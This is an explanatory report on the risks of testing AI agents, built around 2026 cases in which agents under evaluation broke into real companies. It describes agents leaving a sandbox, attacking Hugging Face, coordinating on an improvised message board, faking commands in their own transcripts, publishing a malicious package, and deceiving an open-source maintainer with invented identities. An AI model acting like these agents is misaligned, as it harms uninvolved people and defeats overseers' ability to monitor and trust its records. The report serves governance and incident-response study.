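# Governing the risks of testing AI agents

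## How AI agents are tested, and how a test can do harm

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent told to find a fault in a program will open the files, run the code, read the error messages and try again, for hours if its operator allows it. The companies that build these models test them before release, and often afterwards, to find out what the models can do and how they tend to behave. A structured test of this kind is called an evaluation. Red-teaming is testing by deliberately trying to make a system, or the controls around it, fail.

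A developer that learns from tests that its model is good at hacking may add safeguards that block certain requests from the public, or may delay the release. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the decision to release. Testing is therefore mostly a way to prevent harm. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real companies or people who had not agreed to take part.

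### One run, from task to transcript

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The evaluator (whoever conducts the test) first adds scaffolding to the model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the parts of scaffolding as a set of tools, a prompting procedure, and error handling that helps the model when a step goes wrong.

Many hacking tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the evaluator hides a piece of secret text, the flag, on a target computer and tells the agent to retrieve it. A simple program can score the result by checking whether the agent returned the flag. The instructions set the goal but usually leave the method open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the model received a fictional scenario and was told to break into another machine on the network,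 but not how to do it.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to use many skills in sequence. AISI built one called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's internal network. The agent must steal protected data from a database deep inside the network, and the full attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

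The agent works from a virtual machine (a computer imitated in software) stocked with standard security-testing tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a command. The scaffolding executes the command and returns the output, which the model reads before choosing its next command. This loop continues until the agent reaches the goal or the budget runs out. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and the software condenses earlier work during the run so that the agent can continue.

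The 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, and an incomplete attempt still earns a partial score. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished the whole range in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. The range has no active defenders, and AISI does not penalize actions that would trigger an alarm in a real company, so the institute cautions against assuming that the model could attack a well-defended network. The lack of a penalty also means that an agent can use a reckless method without losing marks.

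A test run leaves behind a transcript. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that government institutes from several countries ran together. The transcripts they judged contained the task prompt, every tool call with the agent's reasoning and the tool's output, and the final answer. Two AI models and a set of human annotators then marked each transcript as a pass or a fail.

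Transcripts are also evidence, but only if someone checks them. Anthropic's first search for runs that had reached the internet covered 141,006 runs, and the earliest incident it found in July dated back to April. In a later search, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and its own model then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged, which is more than people could read. An evaluator may learn that an agent did something alarming only months later, even when the transcript recorded all of it.

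### Why evaluators take the safeguards off

A released model comes with several layers of protection. Safety training teaches the model to refuse some requests. The developer also adds filters around the model, including cyber classifiers that block dangerous hacking activity, and monitors how customers use the product. These protections interfere with tests meant to find out how dangerous the model could be.

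An agent that refuses to continue after two steps of The Last Ones scores two out of 32, the same as an agent that doesn't know how to take the third step. An evaluator can't tell the two apart from the score alone, but the difference matters for misuse, because a user may find a way around the refusal and someone who steals the model may remove it. AISI therefore calls it essential that outside evaluators can switch safeguards off and can work with a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the training to refuse. Likewise, OpenAI (2026) says it ran its hacking tests without its production classifiers because it wanted to estimate the models' maximal capabilities. Anthropic says it wants to measure what the underlying model can do, and adds that this is safe only if the evaluator contains the test properly.

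"Safeguards off" covers a range of conditions, however. Anthropic's tests ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring, but the models kept their safety training. OpenAI's models had, in its words, "reduced cyber refusals". AISI disabled the developers' classifiers. Drawing conclusions about a product on sale from a test requires knowing which safeguards were missing. Anthropic judges that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its agents did.

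The argument for removing refusals also applies to tools and effort. A capable human attacker has the internet, so an agent without it may look weaker than it is. AISI's *Incident Report* gives this as a reason for leaving internet access on, and adds that agents needed to download software for the task. Testing with a small token budget would also have understated Mythos Preview's abilities, since its results on the cyber ranges kept improving up to the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects they would have improved further beyond it.

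Evaluators call all this elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. A good evaluator deliberately chooses settings that reduce refusals, give the agent better tools and allow longer runs. Those settings also let the agent do the most damage if something goes wrong.

Some tests don't need real tools. For their tests of fraud and leaks of private information, Seah and colleagues wrote tools that only simulated actions, so no money moved when an agent made a payment. They accepted some loss of realism and noted that using simulated tools helped avoid unanticipated real-world effects.

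### Who controls what

Up to five parties can have a hand in a test, or find themselves caught up in one.

| Party | Who it is | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that built the model | The model and its safety training; which safeguards an evaluator may switch off; when outsiders get access, and for how long |
| Evaluator | Whoever runs the test: the developer, an outside firm or a government institute | The task and its wording, the tools, the budget, the monitoring, the decision to stop |
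| Environment supplier | A firm that builds or hosts the test environment for someone else | The simulated network and its connections to anything beyond it |
| Cloud host | A company that rents out computing machines | The underlying platform, though generally not its customers' settings |
| Outside party | A person or organisation that never agreed to take part | Its own defences |

One organisation often holds several of these roles. OpenAI was testing its own models on its own research systems in July 2026, so it was both the developer and the evaluator. AISI built The Last Ones and runs other companies' models on it.

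When the roles are split, a false assumption can survive because each side thinks the other has dealt with it. Anthropic wrote the instructions for its tests and told the model that it had no internet access, but the environment, which an outside firm called Irregular supplied, did have access. Neither company knew, and Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between them. Anthropic has since counted four such incidents, all in evaluations that Irregular built.

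During the July incident, OpenAI's agents took control of someone else's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said nobody had compromised the platform itself and that a customer had left part of its own system open to anyone on the internet. If that account is right, the customer, not Modal, controlled the weak point. The incident also shows that a cloud host can be drawn into a test it has no part in running.

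Outside evaluators depend heavily on developers. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how the two sides work together. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine a model called Astra before its release, but it got four. A voluntary standard in the field suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Such a short evaluation also leaves less time to check the test environment.

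The outside party has the least control and may not know that anything has happened. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations its agents had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in.

### Four routes from a test to an outsider

A range full of invented companies contains nothing real to damage, so a test there can hurt someone only if the agent, or something it has made, gets outside the range. This can happen by four routes, and a different control fails on each.

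The agent may break containment. Evaluators usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep their actions from affecting anything outside it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had restricted to a single internal service for installing software packages got past that restriction and reached the open internet. A sandbox that contained earlier agents may fail as models improve, so the evaluator has to keep reassessing it.

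Sometimes an agent has no barrier to break because somebody left the test environment open by mistake. This happened in Anthropic's case, where nobody had tested every path to the internet before the runs began. An agent needs no special skill to get out this way, and it may have been told that everything within reach is part of the exercise.

An evaluator may also give an agent internet access on purpose. Harm then occurs when the agent exceeds its scope, meaning the systems and actions that the evaluator has authorised. AISI stresses that its own incident was not an escape from a sandbox. It had granted internet access, and in 10 of 122 runs the agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. AISI had not specifically told the agents not to do this and had no technical barrier in place, so only the model's own training limited what they did. It also had no monitoring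 built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

The fourth route to harm is through the accounts, code and data that an agent creates during a test, which can remain after the run ends. One of Anthropic's agents published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that the agent did not know about and was not trying to attack. Later agents can also use what earlier ones leave behind. At AISI, agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had created, along with its instructions for using them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a model in a separate OpenAI test run that found security keys left over from earlier agent activity and used them to give itself administrator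 rights. The missing control in these cases is clean-up, because switching off an agent does not remove what it has left behind.

These routes can combine. Anthropic's agent, for example, could publish its package only because the environment was open by mistake. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A stronger sandbox doesn't help when an evaluator deliberately grants internet access, and a well-drafted scope won't stop an agent that mistakes real companies for part of the simulation.

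### Testing as a safeguard, 2023 to 2025

Early policy barely addressed any of this. In October 2023, days before hosting the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which described nine practices that companies building the most capable models could adopt. One was evaluation and red-teaming. The government wanted more testing, at several points in a model's life, and wanted outside evaluators to have enough time and access to versions without safety mitigations. The document presents testing as a safeguard, a way to learn about risks before the public is exposed to them.

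When the government considered how a test might itself go wrong, it worried mainly that the model could be stolen or leaked. This is more likely when an evaluator downloads the model onto its own hardware, so the paper suggests access through interfaces that keep the model where it is, identity checks on evaluators, and watermarked copies. For tests that touch on national security, it proposes a secure environment and officials with clearance. The chapter on evaluation contains no advice on confining a model's own actions to the test.

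In other chapters, the government listed tool use and internet access among the stages at which a model may need new mitigations. It also encouraged developers to tell the authorities about any incident in which an AI system, "deployed or not", causes or nearly causes substantial harm. That seems to include an agent breaking into a stranger's database during an evaluation, but reporting, like all the other measures, was voluntary.

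AISI's *Early lessons*, written before the institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, has a similar emphasis. Its section on safety and security deals with protecting information. Staff see only what they need for their role, and code names conceal which company's model is being tested. In one passage, AISI does recognise that a test could itself be dangerous. It wrote that directly exploring whether a model can cause large-scale harm would be unsafe, so evaluators might use a proxy task instead.

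These two documents come from one government, and others may have worried sooner. But the emphasis made sense for the models of the time, because an agent that struggles with beginners' exercises poses little threat to outsiders, even with internet access. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations only in February 2025, with a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them when the institute later tested it. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

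That leaves three questions. The first is whether testing agents needs its own rules, or whether ordinary security practice or a single set of rules covering training through release is enough. The second is what an evaluator must manage differently from a company running a released product, given that the evaluator has deliberately removed the product's protections. The third is whether the developer, the evaluator, or the firm that supplied the environment is responsible when a test harms someone who never agreed to be part of it.

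## What went wrong in the tests of 2026

Almost everything public about these incidents comes from the organisations that ran the tests, and most of them wrote their accounts within days or weeks of finding out. Anthropic has already revised its first account, and the revision makes its incidents look worse. Outsiders have provided two partial checks on these accounts. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into, described the attack before it knew who was behind it, and OpenAI later let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days.

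### A sandbox that did not hold

In July 2026, OpenAI was using its own research systems to run ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it meant to isolate the agents from the internet. They could install software only through an internal service that kept copies of public packages. The company had left out its cyber classifiers, as well as the system prompts and automatic reviews that its products carry. One of the two models tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The other, which did most of what followed, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never intended to release.

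The package service had failed before. On June 26, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run took administrator control of it. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. The run continued until the service crashed late on July 4. OpenAI then took the service offline, blocked the weak points the agents had used, told the software's maker about the flaw, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents had also been using the service since May to leave each other notes, first during training runs. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of this at the time.

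On July 8, one day after the tests resumed, agents reached the public internet again through a different flaw in the same service. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to their tasks, and they collected Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. By July 11 they were running their own commands on the company's production systems. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised process to administrative access across several computer clusters.

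The agents did substantial harm to Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its data-processing workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They also read private datasets and took a private file from a user's account, so the harm extended to people who stored data there. Some of the private data ended up in public repositories, in at least one case after an agent had encrypted it. The agents proposed a change to the company's source code, but it never reached production. They also used an account at another, unnamed company for storage and took over the exposed application on Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

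The best evidence on how many agents took part comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a message board that other agents had improvised on the package service, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was under way, over 90% took part.

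These counts are approximate because the three researchers reconstructed the timestamps and used automated classifiers to sort the messages. They concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not examine how OpenAI had responded. They gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information, but say the text notes any redaction important to their conclusions. Agents had also been working on ways to falsify their own transcripts, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, some of the recorded commands were fake. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but investigators can no longer assume that a transcript is accurate.

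Hugging Face noticed the attack first and cut off the agents' access on July 13, according to a timeline that Dubach summarises on his blog. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when the company disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it had already told law enforcement but did not know whose agent was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

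OpenAI was slower. On July 17 it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert flagged agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, which at first seemed unrelated to the breach. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI stopped the evaluation and disclosed its role on July 21. The alert that led to the agents' discovery came eleven days after they first reached the internet.

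### Tests that ran with the internet left on

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing the records of its own hacking evaluations on July 23. Anthropic stopped all of these evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. On July 27 it notified those organisations and Irregular, the environment supplier. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had done something similar. The organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so it is quite possible that none of this would have come out if Hugging Face had been less alert.

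All of Anthropic's incidents began with the same misunderstanding about internet access, in tests that ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring. The incidents differed a good deal after that.

In July, Anthropic described an incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 as the most serious. The fictional company that the model had to attack shared its name with a real one, and in four runs the model attacked the real company's systems. Anthropic's July account mentions stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its September assessment of the models' behaviour adds that, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded all the users' email addresses, collected their chat histories and deleted a user's account. It stopped only when the company's system no longer responded.

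Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package on PyPI. It needed an email address to register an account, and it spent much of the run trying to get one, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security firms that collect new packages and open them in isolation. But one firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into the firm's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package, and the agent was preparing another when its session timed out.

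In the third incident, an unreleased research model lost its practice target because the environment was configured to shut the machine down after 24 hours. It looked for the target on the open internet, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic first wrote in September that the model had penetrated several neighbouring systems, then corrected this to say that it had tried several and got into one.

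Anthropic's July search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own practice target. It tried to quit the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into a machine belonging to an outside party, gathered credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model had used up its token budget. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to September 9, about eight months after the incident.

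Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to intervene.

Three other developers had problems in tests connected with Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models broke into a real website whose domain matched the name of the model's fictional target. Like Anthropic's, the model had been told that it had no internet access. It found credentials and used them to operate the site. When OpenAI published its account in August, Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, but Irregular's audit was still going on.

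eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* reports that Meta blamed a configuration error by the testing firm for its Muse Spark 1.1 model's unintended internet access. The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* reports that the model then used a software vulnerability to get into another company's systems and modified part of that company's internal environment.

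Google's case surfaced after the others. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a news report that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, during a test that Irregular ran. Gemini guessed passwords to get into one company and used credentials it had found in a public repository to get into the other two. Google has confirmed the break-ins.

Anthropic's four incidents come close to sharing a single fault, since they happened in one supplier's environment and the agent in the January incident got out by the same path as the research model. For Meta's incident, the link rests on the word of the supplier, Irregular, whose spokesperson told BBC News that it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as the one already disclosed, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. OpenAI also blames a misconfiguration that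 left the internet open, and says Irregular had told it of related incidents at other labs from the same environment. The link to Google's incident is less certain. A shared supplier makes a shared fault likely, but Irregular could have run Google's test in a different environment with a different problem.

According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular says that the Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI cases involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated hacking, and that no open issues remain. The developers agree on the first point. The agents mostly got in through weak passwords, exposed credentials and other basic lapses.

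If every target was different, these tests reached nine outside organisations: four through Anthropic's models, three through Google's, and one each through OpenAI's and Meta's. The true number may be smaller, because several agents may have reached the same company. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a fictional target that happened to share a real company's name, and neither identifies the company. Anthropic's agent also found user accounts with names like those a hacking exercise would produce, and Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left them there.

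### Internet access that the evaluator granted

AISI deliberately left the internet connection open. Between July 25 and 28, it was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models with their cyber classifiers off. OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. The instructions did not limit how the agents could use the internet.

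AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them into accepting the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. AISI says it had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way.

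GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, both in a single run. For one, it picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. For the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system connected to the server.

AISI noticed this on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and shut down every run within an hour. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic, though the agents had by then been active for up to three days.

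AISI found no evidence of real-world harm beyond some limited effects in contained circumstances. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that several cases came close to causing harm, and that people's vigilance prevented it rather than a technical barrier. The maintainer and the others the agent approached also had to deal with a campaign of deception they had never agreed to take part in, a burden that a count of successful attacks omits.

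The table sorts the cases by the four routes from a test to an outsider. Some cases appear under the fourth route even though another control failed first.

| Route | Case | Internet access | How it came to light | Effect on outside parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent broke containment | OpenAI's own test, July | Not intended | Hugging Face caught the attack; OpenAI made the link on July 20 | Credentials, private code and users' data taken from Hugging Face; systems at two other services misused |
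| Environment left open | Anthropic, early Opus 4.6, January | Not intended | Anthropic found it in August | One machine entered; one person's information read |
| Environment left open | Anthropic, Opus 4.7, four runs | Not intended | Anthropic's review, July | Users' data taken and an account deleted |
| Environment left open | Anthropic, research model | Not intended | Anthropic's review, July | One company's application entered |
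| Environment left open | OpenAI's model in Irregular's test | Not intended | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 | One website entered and operated |
| Environment left open | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Not intended | Meta disclosed it soon after Anthropic's first report | One company's systems entered and modified |
| Environment left open (probable) | Google, Gemini, May | Probably not intended | Google confirmed it after the other cases | Three companies' systems entered |
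| Agent exceeded its scope | AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Intended | AISI's security monitoring, July 28 | People deceived and sent harmful files; no successful attack found |
| Something left behind | Anthropic, Mythos 5's package | Not intended | Anthropic's review, July | 15 systems ran the package; one firm's database entered |
| Something left behind | AISI, agents reusing earlier accounts and tokens | Intended | AISI's review after July 28 | Further misuse of public services |

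### How often it happened

AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten runs, nine by Mythos 5 and one by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 had 43 runs in total and Sol had 35, so their rates work out to 21% and 3%. AISI reports no such actions in the 44 runs of the other five models.

Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs. One of those incidents involved four runs, so six runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500. This per-run rate is the better one to compare with AISI's, which also counts by the run. AISI's rate for Mythos 5 is nearly 5,000 times Anthropic's overall rate.

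AISI's and Anthropic's rates have different denominators, so they don't show that AISI's test was 5,000 times as dangerous or that Anthropic's were very safe. All 122 of AISI's runs had a working internet connection. Anthropic's total consists of runs in which Claude could have obtained access, which is a much looser condition, and a run in a properly sealed environment can't harm an outsider however the agent behaves. Estimating how often agents misbehave when they have the opportunity would require dividing by the number of runs with an open connection.

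The total of 481 million transcripts is also somewhat arbitrary, because Anthropic's wider search included training, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subordinate agents. By the time of that search Anthropic knew of seven affected runs, or one for every 69 million transcripts, but that figure should not reassure anyone because the search was so broad.

Anthropic and AISI also counted different things. Anthropic counted cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real system, and said only that its wider search had found nothing else of similar or worse severity. AISI counted attempts, including failed ones, so its count includes Sol's server, which never worked and which Anthropic probably would not have counted. AISI's staff could also check 122 runs using both automated scanning and expert reading, whereas Anthropic's first automated search, which was over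 a thousand times larger, missed an incident.

The tasks differed too. AISI set its agents a difficult range, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that there was no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered many kinds of exercises and several models. In most of them, the model had been told that it was offline. An agent that can finish its task in the intended way has little reason to try another.

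Even AISI's comparison between the two models is weaker than the rates of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol suggest. If all the runs had been independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and under 1% to about 15% for Sol. But they weren't independent. Later agents reused material an earlier one had left behind, so runs that started after it appeared were a different test from runs that started before. Sol's single bad run involved a token left by another developer's agent, presumably Mythos 5's, since AISI reports unsanctioned actions by no third model. Without that token, Sol might have had one unsanctioned action instead of two, or possibly none.

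OpenAI's incident shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. If "tens of thousands" of agents means 20,000 to 100,000, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were 0.7% to 3.5% of the total. Of the agents that were on the message board as the attack sped up, over 90% took part. The difference is mostly due to whether an agent happened to find the board, so neither percentage is much help in predicting how one agent would behave alone.

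Anthropic has since tried to measure the behaviour in simulated hacking exercises, with an imitation of the internet, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these results carry over to real systems, partly because the newer models took harmful actions only after their output had correctly described their surroundings as simulated. The measured rate for Mythos 5 was 21% in another exercise, but Anthropic designed these exercises to bring the behaviour out.

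## The case for treating agent testing as a high-risk activity of its own

The full case for giving tests their own rules is spread across several writers and agencies, and those who come closest to making it each ask for something narrower. Anna August, an AI auditor, argues in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) for independent audits that cover testing environments as well as released products. She would extend general oversight to tests and does not ask for a separate regime. Toh (2026), at the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, wants safeguards to cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, has gone furthest in treating testing as a separate subject. Its *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) covers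 tests of hacking ability but not production environments, and it is advisory.

### The argument in steps

Evaluators often test a model that nobody outside the developer has used, to find out what it can do. They therefore have to choose the containment before they know how capable the agent is. An unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, also took part.

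Those customers did not have Sol with its filters off, however, and the removal of safeguards is the main difference between testing and ordinary use. Evaluators switch filters off on purpose, and AISI describes this as common practice in evaluations of the most capable models. A company selling a product would treat a filter that stopped working as a fault to fix. A rule that made every developer keep its safeguards on at all times would forbid the tests that show how much those safeguards matter. Rules for tests would have to let evaluators remove safeguards but require other precautions, such as tighter limits on the network or a person watching the run. The Australian guidance draws a similar boundary, concentrating on "higher-risk testing", in which an agent can run code or has tools, credentials or network access, or in which the evaluator has reduced or disabled the model's safeguards.

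Hacking tests also reward an agent for persisting at something harmful. AISI says the agent in its own incident was trying to complete the task, and the institute sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. In *Accidental breach*, Simon Blanchette says that human security testers recognise when to stop, while an agent pursuing a goal may treat the limits of the test as another obstacle. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. Agents also overstep outside hacking tests. August describes a university's AI agent that was meant to answer general questions about the academic calendar but had started opening students' personal records.

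Agent tests can also harm people who never consented to them. Professional security testers begin with the owner's permission and a defined scope, but as Blanchette points out, OpenAI could authorise an attack only on its own systems, not on Hugging Face's. He adds that a small business might not have had the tools to notice the intrusion or the records to reconstruct it. The evaluator gains knowledge from a test even if the damage falls on a stranger, and loose containment is cheaper and can make the test more realistic. An evaluator left to itself may therefore take more risk than the stranger would accept. But products can harm bystanders too, so the lack of consent is a good reason to regulate testing but a weaker reason to regulate it separately.

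Finally, rules written for released products may not apply to a model that a company is still testing. A duty that begins when a product is sold does not protect people whom the company's agents reach before then. Rules that take effect only after something has gone wrong have a similar weakness. Blanchette makes this criticism of the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill that would require developers of powerful systems to be able to shut them down. Ordering a company to shut a model down helps only if the company knows what the model is doing, and OpenAI took eleven days to get the alert that led it to its agents. That delay is a reason to set conditions that an evaluator must meet before a test starts.

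The argument also assumes that even good ordinary security would not be enough. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that researchers doubt better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents.

### When the AI system is the source of the incident

On October 16, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave what had gone wrong in these tests a name, "SI control incident". The three US agencies' *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines the term and sets out ten voluntary practices.

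US agencies recently began writing "SI", for "super intelligence", where they used to write "AI". On May 14, the day NIST held a workshop on incident management, one of its computer scientists still used "AI" in his slides, Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By November, when NIST announced its report on the event in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), "SI" had replaced it. The agencies' "SI agent" is what most people in the field call an AI agent, and the term doesn't imply that the systems are cleverer than people.

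A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits an operator has set, either to define the task or to keep humans in charge. The limits can be explicit or implicit, so AISI's incident qualifies even though AISI had never specifically told its agents to leave strangers alone. The actions don't have to affect anyone outside the operator's organization. OpenAI's agents arguably caused a control incident in June when they took administrator control of the internal package service, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

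Ordinary incident response starts from the thing under attack. The US legal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that unlawfully jeopardise information or an information system, or that violate security rules. Officials carried this approach over to AI. The definition from an earlier CISA exercise, quoted by SecurityWeek, covered threats to an AI system, other systems connected with it and the information they hold. Nelson's slides likewise list "victim or target" as the AI role that fits the working definition. NIST, NSA and CISA reverse this by treating the AI system as the source of a control incident.

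The July attack was both a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, whose systems were the target, and a control incident for OpenAI, whose agents were the source. Hugging Face had to find out how someone got in and what they took, while OpenAI had to find out what its agents had been able to reach and why they kept going.

Some control incidents involve no break-in. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders, and moving physical equipment without permission. Eurasia Review's op-ed *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place orders. If it orders anyway, it uses a legitimate account, so a search for an intruder will find nothing. A definition based on compromised systems could also easily exclude the lies that AISI's agent told the open-source maintainer.

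An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. An adversary might direct an agent by hiding commands in material it reads, which is called prompt injection, or by building a concealed trigger into the model. The agencies count the resulting actions as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. This exclusion separates two problems that need different remedies, because defenses against attackers do not prevent actions that no attacker directed.

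In AISI's incident, one agent tried to plant hidden instructions where other people's AI tools might pick them up. If a tool had obeyed, its actions would have counted as instructed, but the agent that planted the instructions would still have caused a control incident. Later agents also followed directions left by an earlier one, and the definition doesn't settle whether another agent in the same test is an "adversarial source".

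Tests that assign the agent to break in are harder still to classify. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic can call the attack uninstructed because the exercise was supposed to stay inside the simulation, but a critic can answer that the agent did roughly what its instructions said. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a similar objection to press coverage of OpenAI's incident. Quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she rejected the word "rogue" for a system working on a task that it "was directed and given access to do".

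The agencies also define a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An example would be an agent that works in an environment mistakenly left open to the internet but never uses the connection. If somebody notices and records the near miss, the evaluator can close the gap before anyone gets hurt. August asks every organisation she audits for such records, and most have none. The university in her example fixed the fault but kept no official record of it. She calls that case a near miss because the agent did nothing further with the students' data after opening their records, although under the US definition opening them might already count as a control incident.

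The Eurasia Review op-ed calls for a standard report format covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it, and the effects. Common definitions would also have made AISI's and Anthropic's counts easier to compare.

### The guidance covers more than tests

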